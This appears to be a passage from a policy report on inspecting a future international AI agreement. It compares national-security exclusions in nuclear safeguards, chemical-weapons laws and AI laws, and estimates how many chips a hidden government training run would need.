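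The NSA may go further and restrict AI work on cryptography. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) attributes the plans to two people familiar with the matter. As Wheatley describes them, researchers at private labs would need security clearances to continue their work, the agency would see new code-breaking discoveries first, and commercial models would be less able to find weaknesses in encryption. It isn't clear how the agency could enforce this. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said of the plan, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Many of the researchers are also foreigners, who might lose access to their own work.

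In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers were unaffected. They did not announce a pause. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. The White House promoted the statement alongside one from its intelligence director, which *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes as a coordinated effort to calm the public.

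There is good reason for this secrecy, because a published method could help criminals and foreign spies before banks and websites have changed their encryption. But it would complicate inspections. If inspectors had visited one of these labs in August and asked what its largest cluster was doing, the researchers could have shown them the logs. In December, answering the same question about the same machines might reveal a state secret.

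This is another reason to base the duty to declare a site on its number of chips. If the duty depended on how the chips were used, a government could take a site off the list whenever researchers there found something sensitive, perhaps in good faith. With a chip count, the site stays on the list, and the only dispute is over what inspectors may see inside.

### Compulsory powers and part ownership

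The cryptography pause began as a request, but the US government can also compel companies. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make firms give government orders priority over other customers and can demand information from industry. In 2023, President Joe Biden's administration used the act to order companies to report large training runs, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. News reports in February 2026 said that Hegseth had threatened to use the act against Anthropic.

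Of those two uses, a reporting rule would help inspectors, because it gives the national authority a list of training runs that it can pass on to them. An order to do secret work would hinder them, because it lets the government take over a declared cluster without any change visible from outside, except perhaps that the lab's researchers stop publishing and its commercial customers wait longer.

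The government can also keep a model's existence secret. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Inspectors with only a list of released products would not know that those models existed, so they would do better to ask for records of training runs.

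Part ownership gives a government influence with much less secrecy. The US government acquired about a tenth of Intel without getting a board seat. China has used smaller stakes to get more control. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. Neither purchase would have stopped an inspector from counting chips, but a government that owns shares in a lab has the same motive as a sponsor to shield it by other means. Part ownership is one of the easier ties to discover, because publicly listed companies must usually disclose large shareholders.

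### Proposals for a government project

Proposals to nationalise frontier AI differ widely in what the state would own. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He thought the labs might join voluntarily and work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon, with the core researchers moving to a secure location. He did not expect officials simply to seize the companies.

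In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It wanted Congress to give the executive branch long-term contracting powers and money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked the defense secretary to give AI supplies the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. The companies would stay in private hands, but the combination of large contracts and compulsory powers could make much of the industry secret.

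*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a public-private project run by the United States with its allies. It would begin with a pilot, later absorb the remaining projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that shared control would make it more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project belonging to one state or to large technology companies.

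The best argument for a government project is security. In 2024, according to Belfield, no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. Stopping a capable foreign intelligence service is harder. Aschenbrenner also argued that if AI becomes a decisive military technology, an elected government with courts and a chain of command should direct it, rather than a company's chief executive.

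That argument is weaker if the government is the main danger. A president who controlled the only frontier AI project could use it against domestic opponents, and no rival company would have a comparable system. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), thought merging the projects would be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. They were unsure whether merging would increase the risks of model theft and racing with China.

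Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be hard to hide and could provoke China to sabotage it or build its own. Fear of sabotage would give a government another reason to conceal its data centers, including from inspectors.

### Inspecting one project instead of several firms

Inspectors would have some advantages with a single project. They would deal with one management and fewer training sites, and the government couldn't blame a company for an error in the declaration. If two rival states each had one project, each leader could also order a pause without persuading five chief executives.

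A project that aimed for the largest possible training runs would be hard to hide. Belfield estimates that the biggest run feasible by 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. Satellites and electricity records would reveal a site of that size. But a government might want a smaller run. A run of 10^26 operations, a common regulatory threshold in 2024, would take about 30,000 H100 chips three months running at 40 percent of their peak speed. The chips and their cooling might draw around 40 megawatts, which a large military base could plausibly accommodate. As algorithms improve, a run of that size produces a better model.

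Inspectors would also lose most of the outside evidence that private firms create. Customers can test a commercial model's abilities, investors ask where the money went, and competitors notice who is buying chips and hiring researchers. Companies also sue the government, as Anthropic did. Nationalisation could end all of this, though the buildings would still be visible.

Leaks would probably become rarer too. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government needs four firms for a secret program, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of leaking it within a year. The chance that at least one leaks is about 59 percent. If a single state project also has a 20 percent chance, replacing the firms with it cuts the risk by about two thirds. This gain disappears if the government only needed one firm.

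Nationalisation could make inspection easier or harder, depending on what the agreement limits. One large project could be easier to check than dozens of commercial data centers if the agreement caps the number of chips in a country. But if it restricts what a state may train, a single secret project looks considerably harder to check, because inspectors would have to learn what the chips are doing from the people with the strongest reason to hide it. Nationalisation would probably make inspection harder overall, because most of the dangers that people want an AI agreement to prevent come from what states train and how they use it.

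An agreement can reduce that loss by requiring private firms to register their chips by serial number before any takeover. A government that later nationalises a lab with 200,000 registered chips must then account for all of them, even if it closes the building to inspectors. The register won't cover chips that the government buys afterwards unless manufacturers report those sales too.

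## Writing the exclusion: what nuclear-weapon states keep out of safeguards

A government that has placed AI work inside military sites will want a treaty clause that keeps inspectors out of them. Negotiators could model it on the national-security exclusions in the IAEA agreements of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). These exclusions, the oldest dating from the 1970s, let a state keep security-related sites, activities or information out of inspection.

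### Why the five offered safeguards at all

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work. During the negotiations, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries complained that inspections would cost their nuclear companies money and might expose trade secrets, while American and British competitors would escape both. On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson promised that once the treaty's safeguards were in operation, the United States would accept them on all its nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar promise two days later, and the other three nuclear-weapon states eventually made offers of their own.

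The five nuclear-weapon states' safeguards agreements are called voluntary offer agreements. Britain signed its current one after deciding to leave Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body. The preamble, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2018), still gives the 1967 motive of showing other countries that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a page by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the same reason for all five agreements.

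The offers were meant to treat companies fairly, and nobody expected them to reveal weapons programs. The five nuclear-weapon states were known to have nuclear weapons, and the treaty did not require them to open their weapons plants, so an inspector who never saw a British warhead factory missed no violation. If an AI agreement limited what the major powers could train, a government might be breaking it at the excluded site. Negotiators who copy the nuclear wording would therefore be using it for a purpose its drafters did not intend.

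### What the offers cover

| State | What the government makes eligible | What the IAEA selected in 2024 | Short-notice visits under the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All civil facilities, minus national-security exclusions | 1 storage site | Yes, minus national-security exclusions |
| United Kingdom | All civil facilities, minus national-security exclusions | 1 enrichment plant, 2 storage sites | Limited |
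| France | Civil facilities it designates | 1 fuel plant, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant | Limited |
| Russia | Civil facilities it designates | 1 storage site | None |
| China | Civil facilities it designates | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant | None |

The 2024 selections and the differences in visiting rights come from Hiroshima Prefecture's 2026 survey of nuclear policy. The IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989) already distinguished the broad American and British offers from those of the other three nuclear-weapon states.

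Each of the five nuclear-weapon states writes its own list of eligible facilities, and the IAEA chooses from it. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), the agency considers whether a selection would satisfy the state's other agreements, whether inspectors could gain experience with new methods or equipment, and whether checking material before export would save work in the receiving country. These criteria do not include suspicion of the host government. The agency selected ten facilities across the five states in both 2023 and 2024. It selected only one in the United States, a storage site, although the country has one of the world's largest nuclear industries.

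All five can also withdraw nuclear material from safeguards and use it for military purposes. Britain may remove a facility from its list at any time for national security reasons, but it must tell the IAEA in advance, as it must when it withdraws material.

The IAEA's conclusions about the five nuclear-weapon states are correspondingly narrow. For 2023, it concluded that all nuclear material in 74 other states had remained in peaceful activities. For the five, it concluded only that safeguarded material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or had been withdrawn from safeguards as the agreements allow. That conclusion doesn't cover weapons production, so any of the five could have doubled its warhead output that year without affecting it.

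An AI agreement could end up in the same position even if governments listed many facilities. The United States might make 400 data centers eligible for inspection, and an inspectorate with a small budget might visit three. The inspectorate would have little reason to visit more if the government could move the chips into a military program the following week.

### The American exclusion, clause by clause

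The best-documented exclusion is in the US Additional Protocol, in force since January 2009. The United States accepted the full text of the model protocol written for other countries and added paragraphs on national security. NRC's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* reproduces two of these paragraphs.

The first commits the United States to apply the protocol, "excluding only instances where its application would result in access by the Agency" to certain things. This wording is fairly strict, because inspection is the default and no whole ministry or industry is exempt by name. The government has to identify a particular instance in which inspection would reveal something protected.

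The exclusion covers "activities with direct national security significance to the United States". The word "direct" should narrow this a good deal. A factory that makes reactor parts for the Navy would presumably qualify, while one that only strengthens the economy would not. But the paragraph doesn't define the phrase or specify who decides whether an activity fits it.

The paragraph then extends the protection to locations or information "associated with such activities". This could cover an ordinary office that holds a sensitive drawing. It also lets the government choose how much to exclude. If one document is secret, the government can withhold the document or close the building to inspectors.

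The second paragraph gives the United States a separate right to use managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets but still let inspectors answer their question. This right applies "without prejudice" to the exclusion, so a government that lets inspectors into part of a sensitive site can still shut them out later. That makes it safer for officials to try managed access first, though they don't have to.

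The Pentagon's internal rules settle most of the questions the treaty left open, and in the Pentagon's favour. The Department of Defense's *Application of the National Security Exclusion* (2019) defines the exclusion as a "unilateral right" of any lead agency with a security interest at stake. It interprets "direct" national security significance so broadly that the word barely limits the exclusion. Training, supply, research, infrastructure and personnel all count as activities of direct significance. The exclusion also covers places that the department owns, leases, funds or uses, or once did, and a civilian facility can qualify because it is near a military one.

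Congress turned part of this right into a prohibition. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* bars any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance from being declared or inspected under the protocol. An official who thought opening such a site would be harmless and might reassure other countries would first have to argue that the site lacked this significance.

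### How a contractor's site drops out of the declaration

If a company with a Pentagon contract does research on uranium enrichment that it has to report under the protocol, it tells the Pentagon manager in charge of its contract. DFARS's *National security exclusion*, part of the Pentagon's procurement rules, lets the manager either assess whether and under what conditions inspectors could visit, or send the department's treaty office a written justification for keeping them out.

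Meanwhile the company sends its annual form, due by 31 January, to the Commerce Department. A Pentagon official called the Nuclear Treaty Manager gets the information and passes it to the armed services and other parts of the Defense Department, which have 60 days to respond. They must approve any declaration that doesn't touch an activity of direct national security significance, and they report the others for exclusion. If they lack the information to decide, they exclude the declaration until they have it.

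The treaty manager checks the exclusions and sends Commerce a single list. The president must then tell Congress what is being added to or removed from the US declaration, and why, at least 60 days before the declaration goes to the IAEA. The IAEA is due to receive the annual update by 15 May, 104 days after the company's deadline. That isn't enough time for both a full 60-day military review and 60 days in Congress, so officials must work faster or start earlier. When they run out of time, the default is to exclude.

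Our imaginary company would probably leave no trace in the declaration. The report to Congress covers entries that the president wants to add or remove, and the company was never on the list. Under the Pentagon's procedure, the treaty manager notifies other American departments, but there is no step for notifying the IAEA. Britain's rules are better in this respect because the IAEA at least learns that material has been withdrawn.

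The military can also exclude an activity that is already in the declaration, for a fixed period or indefinitely, if threats or operations change. If officials disagree about an exclusion and can't settle the matter before inspectors arrive, the Pentagon's members of the host team must apply the exclusion until the disagreement is settled.

Under the instruction, the department is to use managed access as far as possible and exclude sites only where managed access won't protect its secrets. Other agencies can dispute a decision. But they all work for the same government, and an official who excludes too much faces less trouble than one who lets a foreign inspector see a secret. An AI agreement could reverse the default by keeping every site on the list until a named senior official signs an exclusion and the inspectorate is notified.

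### Limits on the inspectors' instruments

Congress also restricted what inspectors can do at sites they are allowed to enter. Environmental sampling is one of the IAEA's best methods for finding hidden nuclear work. Inspectors wipe surfaces or collect soil, water or air, and a laboratory looks for particles that the declared activities couldn't have produced. A few particles of highly enriched uranium can reveal an undeclared program.

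US law forbids environmental sampling under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, whether at single locations or across wide areas, unless the president reports three findings to Congress. The sampling must be necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect undeclared nuclear work in a state without nuclear weapons. It must not give the agency access to anything of direct national security significance. And the United States must have had enough opportunity to consult the agency or have requested the visit.

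The first condition rules out sampling to check whether the American declaration is complete, which is the obvious reason to take a sample. Congress also ruled out sampling to set a good example or build political support for sampling elsewhere. These limits are defensible under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the United States is allowed to have a weapons program and a sample could reveal details of it. Similar limits could ruin an AI inspection, because a legislature could ratify an AI treaty, admit the inspectors, and forbid them to attach a power meter or read a chip's logs. The treaty itself should therefore list the instruments that inspectors may use and require states to report any domestic law that restricts them.

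### Britain's published withdrawals

Britain publishes a table each year of the nuclear material it has withdrawn from safeguards. For 2024, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reported 33 notifications covering 586 kg of depleted uranium, one covering a few milligrams of uranium and thorium, and none involving enriched uranium. ONR's *Withdrawals for 2025* lists 26 notifications covering 408 kg of depleted uranium, and again none involving enriched uranium. The other withdrawals in 2025 were 5 grams of uranium and traces of plutonium, uranium and thorium, for analysis.

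Depleted uranium is left over from enrichment. It makes good radiation shielding because it is very dense, but it can't serve as the explosive core of a bomb. The British containers went temporarily to defence sites while staff there replaced spent radioactive sources. The smaller samples came from civil organisations because no facility outside safeguards had material in the right form and quantity.

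These tables are some evidence of restraint, because Britain can legally withdraw material from safeguards for weapons but reports withdrawing it for shielding and laboratory samples. Publishing a false table would also be risky, since the IAEA receives the withdrawal notices and inspects some of the facilities. For 2023, the agency reported no withdrawals from the British facilities it had selected for inspection.

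But the tables record only what crosses from the civil side to the military side in a year, not the amount already there. In 1998 the British government disclosed that its defence stocks outside safeguards included 7.6 tonnes of plutonium and 21.9 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. It also undertook to stop withdrawing material from safeguards for weapons and to limit any other withdrawals to small quantities unsuitable for explosives. With stocks of that size, it could stop those withdrawals and still keep its weapons. A reader who had only the tables might conclude that Britain's military nuclear activity was limited to a few minor transfers.

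An AI version would have the same weakness. A government could truthfully report moving 600 chips from declared data centers to the military while the defence ministry ran 60,000 it had bought directly. Inspectors would need to know both how many chips were transferred each year and how many the military had in total. They could learn the first from notices like Britain's, but the second would require a disclosure like that of 1998, preferably repeated every year.

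### Choices for an AI exclusion

Negotiators first have to decide whether to exclude a site, an activity or only information. Excluding a site is easy to administer, because both sides know its boundary and inspectors can watch what goes through the gate, but the government can move any work inside. Excluding an activity, such as training models for weapons, is narrower in principle, but inspectors would have to take the government's word for which work was excluded, because the same chips can do military and commercial work. If the exclusion covers only information, the site stays in the declaration and inspectors can count the chips there, but they cannot see certain files and screens, which may contain what they need to know.

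The American nuclear clause covers all three, and officials can choose any of them. An AI clause would be tighter if it let governments withhold information anywhere but close only a limited number of sites, and if it counted every chip towards the national total, wherever the chip was. A later part of this report covers how inspectors could get answers about a closed site.

Governments face a harder choice about whether to disclose the size of the exclusion. The number of chips in military hands is useful to an enemy, and yearly figures would show how fast a program was growing. A government could also give a false figure. But if the size is secret, a government can use the exclusion to explain any gap between the chips known to have entered the country and those inspectors find. Suppose sales and customs records put 5 million H100-equivalents in a country, and inspectors find 4.94 million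 at declared sites. If the government has disclosed an exclusion of 55,000, it still has to explain the other 5,000. If the size is secret, it can say that all 60,000 are in the exclusion, and it could say the same if 600,000 were missing.

That seems a strong enough reason to require a figure. Governments might agree to give the inspectorate one national total in confidence, without locations. The total would reveal something, but Britain has published more than that about its plutonium.

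A *cap* would stop a government from declaring a very large exclusion. It would also let rivals work out the worst case, which they can't do if the exclusion is open-ended. Defence ministries would object that nobody can predict how much computing power a future war might require. Each government might also treat the cap as an allowance and use all of it. Enforcing a cap would require an accurate count of the country's chips. If inspectors' estimate of the national stock could be wrong by 2 percent, they could not enforce a cap of 1 percent.

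The last choice is who decides whether an exclusion is justified. The Pentagon would let the state decide alone, and there is a sensible argument for this. Reviewers can't judge whether a secret deserves protection without learning much of it, and they may come from countries that want it. But if nobody else can review an exclusion, a government can interpret words like "direct" and "only" however it likes.

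Some treaties fall between these positions. Britain's agreement with the IAEA lets either side take most disputes over its interpretation to three arbitrators, and the clause doesn't expressly exempt national-security exclusions. In 2019, a World Trade Organization panel hearing a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review a state's use of the organisation's security exception. The panel examined whether there was an emergency in international relations and whether Russia's measures were plausibly connected to it, but largely left Russia to judge whether they were necessary. The United States rejects this reading and maintains that a state alone judges its security interests.

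Reviewers of an AI exclusion could similarly check that an authorised official had signed it, that the chips were in the national total and that the exclusion hadn't expired, without asking what the chips were for. This would catch a government that used the clause for convenience or stretched it well past its stated size, but not one that lied about the purpose.

### Would the major powers sign without one?

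Many people with experience of arms control would say this discussion has no practical value, because no major power will sign an AI agreement without a broad exclusion that it controls. Nuclear history gives this view considerable support. All five nuclear-weapon states insisted on exclusions. China and Russia accepted no short-notice visits under their Additional Protocols. The United States signed its protocol in June 1998 but did not bring it into force until January 2009, even though the text included the exclusion. An AI agreement would require more of governments that see the technology as a source of military advantage.

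The safeguards offers of the five nuclear-weapon states are limited evidence of what governments would accept in a reciprocal agreement. The five made the offers as a gesture to other countries and got no inspections of one another's weapons in return, so they had no reason to expose their own secrets. Weapon states have accepted more intrusive inspections when they got something in return. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors lived outside a missile plant in Utah and American inspectors lived outside one at Votkinsk. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, although some members later passed domestic laws that limit them.

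In an agreement between rivals, every exclusion applies to both sides. If the United States won the right to hide 200,000 chips from inspectors, China would have the same right. The Pentagon might still want the bargain if it thought it would make better use of the secrecy or could find China's chips through intelligence. But the White House would have to weigh the benefit of hiding American chips against the loss of inspectors' access to Chinese ones, a tradeoff that hardly arose in the nuclear offers.

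Countries without large AI programs would also have a say if the agreement needed them. Hiroshima Prefecture reports that in 2025 the states of the Non-Aligned Movement were still calling for the nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards without exclusions. A country asked to open its only large data center might likewise object that the United States and China had kept their most important ones closed.

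Some exclusion is probably unavoidable. A state's threat to sign nothing unless the exclusion is secret and unlimited may be sincere, but a negotiator would also make that threat as an opening position. It seems reasonable to concede early that states may protect military information, while insisting on notice of each closed site and a total number of chips. If a power refuses to give even a confidential total, the others should judge the agreement's value on the assumption that it leaves that power's military program unrestricted.

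### What 32,000 chips could do

The other side can judge how large an exclusion to tolerate by calculating how many chips a large training run needs. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, or 4 × 10^14 at 40 percent utilisation. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip would complete about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore need about 32,000 chips, slightly more than the earlier estimate of 30,000. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts.

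In a country with 5 million H100-equivalents, these chips are 0.64 percent of the stock. An exclusion of 1 percent, which a negotiator might think modest, would cover 50,000 chips, enough to complete a run of this size every 58 days, or about six a year.

Models of that size can still be competitive. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. An exclusion of well under 1 percent could therefore hold enough computing power to train a model comparable to some of the best on the market.

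A self-sufficient secret program would need more than this, because researchers also use chips for experiments and failed runs, and the finished model needs chips to run on. A government could skip much of the experimentation if a commercial lab gave it tested methods or a trained model to start from. The contracts and compulsory powers described above make that a realistic possibility.

Any threshold of this kind becomes less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. After two years, the run that took 32,000 chips would take about 3,600 and draw around 5 megawatts. Better chips would reduce the power further. The most dangerous model a government could train below the treaty's unchanged threshold would then be much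 more capable.

A cap written as a percentage becomes outdated even faster. If the national stock doubled every year, a 1 percent exclusion would grow from 50,000 H100-equivalents to 200,000 in two years. On the same assumptions, it could then hold about 56 of those runs at once, up from one.

Negotiators could write the cap as a fixed number of H100-equivalents and lower it on a schedule, with a yearly technical review that can change the pace. The schedule should continue if the review ends in deadlock, since the state with the largest hidden program would otherwise have a reason to block agreement. Lowering the threshold for declaring a site would leave inspectors less time for the military site they were worried about. At 10,000 chips, they might deal with a few hundred sites, but at 1,000 they would have to deal with many universities, banks and ordinary cloud companies.

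## Domestic laws that let a government refuse inspectors or exempt its own AI

The nuclear exclusions are in the safeguards agreements, so other countries can read them and object. A government can also create an exclusion later, in the domestic law that puts a treaty into effect. The United States did this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it signed in January 1993 and ratified in April 1997. In October 1998, Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act*, which lets the president turn inspectors away.

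### The president's power to refuse

The power comes from one sentence, still in the U.S. Code, that lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. This is a low bar because the president doesn't have to show that the site holds a secret or that inspectors couldn't avoid seeing it. The sentence isn't limited to challenge inspections, so it also seems to cover routine visits.

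The convention has no general exception of this kind. Asada's legal analysis, *The Challenge Inspection System of the CWC* (2006), finds that a state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though it may limit what inspectors see on site. The convention makes one allowance for domestic law. The host must give the greatest access it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. A government that couldn't get a warrant in time would therefore not be in breach. But the same paragraph forbids states from using this allowance to hide a violation, and it doesn't mention national security.

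Asada concludes that the United States would break the convention if a president used the power, because a state can't use its own law to excuse breaching a treaty. It is harder to argue that having the power without ever using it is a breach.

American warrant rules could let the government block an inspection less visibly. If a site's owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government must get a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. The judge normally hears only from the government. An administration that wanted to protect a contractor could submit a weak application, be denied the warrant, and tell the OPCW that the Constitution prevented the inspection. The law makes this harder by requiring officials to give the judge the evidence from the state that requested the inspection, but nobody outside the government would know what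 other evidence officials had withheld.

### Samples that can't leave the country

The 1998 act also forbids anyone to send a sample collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The convention's Verification Annex lets inspectors send samples to OPCW-designated laboratories if they think it necessary.

This rule is older than the president's power. The Senate made it a condition of ratification in April 1997. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, certified that no American sample would go to a foreign laboratory. The United States then attached the condition to its ratification, so other members at least had notice of it.

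The ban is also easier to defend in law than the refusal power. Article XXII, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) quotes, allows no reservations to the convention's articles, but it allows reservations to the annexes if they are compatible with the convention's purpose. The rules on samples are in an annex, and the United States could argue that its ban is compatible because the samples would still be analysed at home. The OPCW has at times designated American laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore.

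But the US government owns Livermore, so it would be testing samples that might incriminate it. In *Still Rudderless* (1999), the arms-control analyst Amy Smithson points out that American officials would not accept this from a country they suspected. Some officials suggested donating a mobile laboratory to the inspectors, but Smithson thought other members would refuse to approve the equipment or to trust American analysis of an American sample.

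A similar rule for AI would keep chip logs and power readings in the host country, where inspectors would have to analyse them on computers that the host could have tampered with.

### Why Congress wanted these protections

The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) attributes the provisions to concerns about national security and companies' confidential information. Some members of Congress reasonably feared that inspections meant to catch cheaters abroad would expose U.S. secrets.

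However, the groups with the most secrets to protect had not asked for the extra protection. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Smithson, 1998) reports that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the convention's own safeguards for secrets. The Senate Judiciary Committee added the president's power to the bill, along with other disputed sections, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

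The sampling ban may be easier to justify on political grounds than on security grounds. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, only seven more than the two-thirds it needed, and the ban was one of 28 conditions that the White House had accepted. Accepting a bad condition was probably better than losing American ratification. This argument doesn't justify the president's power, because Congress enacted it after the United States had joined.

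Some officials in the Clinton administration defended the power, saying its wording was standard and would protect the country from frivolous requests. Others said no president would ever use it. Smithson replied that the convention already had ways to deter and punish frivolous requests. Senator Pete Domenici, a Republican, argued that a power nobody meant to use "merely opens the door for other nations to follow our lead". Joseph Biden, then a Democratic senator, called the sampling ban a huge loophole. The criticism was especially awkward because in 1984 the United States itself had proposed inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal.

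### Has a president used it?

No public record shows a president using the power. The obvious occasion would be a challenge inspection, but Asada found that no state had requested one in the convention's first eight years, and no request has become publicly known since.

This record is weak evidence of what a president would do if another state asked to inspect a sensitive site. It also doesn't show that the power has been harmless, because other governments may not request an inspection that they expect the president to refuse. Asada suggests that the power may also deter the United States from requesting inspections. If the United States demanded one in Iran, Iran could demand one in return, and the president would have to open the site or break the convention.

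Congress wouldn't necessarily learn of a refusal from the annual report the act requires. The president must report the number of inspections in the United States, the number of inspectors barred, and cases in which other countries disrupted or delayed inspections, but isn't required to report refusing an inspection. The OPCW would know of a refusal because its team would have been turned away.

### Copies abroad

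By May 1998, before the American bill became law, two countries, which Smithson doesn't name, had told the OPCW's director-general, José Bustani, that they would copy the sampling ban.

India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* allows the central government to refuse an inspection of a "Chemical Weapons Production Facility" if it considers the inspection to be against the country's national security or economic interests. This power is narrower than the American one because it covers only one type of site, but it allows broader reasons for refusal. For example, the government could refuse because an inspection would cost too much money. The Act also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories outside India.

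The Indian law strongly resembles the American one, but Indian officials may have reached the same answer because they had the same worries, not because they copied it. India's national authority reports that weapons-related inspections have met the convention's timetable, so the government probably hasn't used its power much. Private firms don't have the same choice, and the Government of India warns them that refusing or delaying an inspection is an offence.

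At a 2003 conference to review the convention, the United States accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons. Iran's delegation replied that the United States was violating the convention too, and cited the American law that implements it. When a government exempts itself from inspection, any country it accuses can easily respond by pointing to the exemption.

A law's definitions can also narrow what a treaty covers, without any official having to turn an inspector away. Plants must declare Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities, but not mixtures that contain only a low concentration of them. Smithson reports that American officials and industry had informally agreed with other governments on a limit of 30 percent. Congress set it at 80 percent. A plant that handled a 50 percent mixture would therefore have to be declared under the informal agreement but not under American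 law.

### Exclusions already in AI law

Two existing AI agreements exclude military and security work. Neither provides for international arms inspections, so a government that uses these exclusions breaks no duty to admit inspectors. The exclusions still matter because governments may reuse the wording, and because a civilian AI regulator that became a national authority might have no legal power over the excluded work.

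Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The article also preserves each member state's powers over national security.

The word "exclusively" matters when a system has several uses. Suppose a company sells the same image-analysis system to an army and a police force. According to the act's introductory recitals, the company must comply because policing is not an excluded purpose, but the army's own use stays exempt. If the army had bought a purely military system and later lent it to the police, the police would have to make sure that it complied. Because the exemption depends on the use, the same software on the same chips can become subject to the law or exempt from it within a day.

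The AI Act doesn't name an official who certifies that a use qualifies for the exemption. In practice the ministry or its supplier decides first, and a regulator can object only after finding out about the system. European courts could make the final decision. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about telephone and internet records, that a government can't escape EU law merely by stating that a measure protects national security. But that case concerned duties on private telecom companies, and the AI Act expressly exempts contractors as well as governments. Courts haven't settled how closely they would examine a defence ministry's claim.

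The act also places separate duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the European market. These duties would not apply to a model that a defence ministry trained for itself and never released, so the European Commission's information about commercial models could be complete without including the ministry's model.

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it still respects international human rights law and its democratic institutions. The article also excludes national defence entirely, without that condition.

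The state itself decides what counts as either. Other members can raise a dispute at their regular conference, but they have no inspectors to send and no court that must hear the case. According to the convention's explanatory report, the convention still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. Deciding coverage by use works for a human rights treaty, where the complaint is usually about how an official used a system on somebody. It would work badly for an agreement limiting what states may train, because the training has finished by the time anyone knows how a government uses the model.

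The EU's term "exclusively" would still be a better starting point for an AI treaty than the Council of Europe's "related to". Under the EU's wording, a cluster that served both a ministry and paying customers would stay within the rules, and a government would have to separate its secret work to exempt it. The Council of Europe's wording could exempt nearly any large data center in a country that considers AI vital to its security.

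### Reviewing a country's law

A drafter can look for these problems before a state joins a treaty. Each state should submit its implementing law, and the drafter should list every clause that lets someone refuse, narrow or delay an inspection. For each clause, the drafter asks who can use it, whether they must report using it, whether anyone can contest it, and whether it would keep the state from meeting a treaty duty. For the American chemical law, the table would look like this one.

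| Provision | Who holds the power | Must its use be reported? | Who can contest it? | Does it defeat a treaty duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal on security grounds | The president | Not specifically, in the annual report to Congress | Other members, at the OPCW; the act provides no appeal | Yes, when used |
| Ban on sending samples abroad | Nobody; it applies automatically | There is no decision to report | Other members; only Congress can repeal it | Arguably, when inspectors need a foreign laboratory |
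| Warrant for a challenge inspection | A judge, if the government applies | No | The act gives the OPCW no role in the hearing | Not if officials apply in good faith |
| Objection to an individual inspector | The president | Yes, the number barred | Other members; US courts can't review it | No, the convention allows objections |
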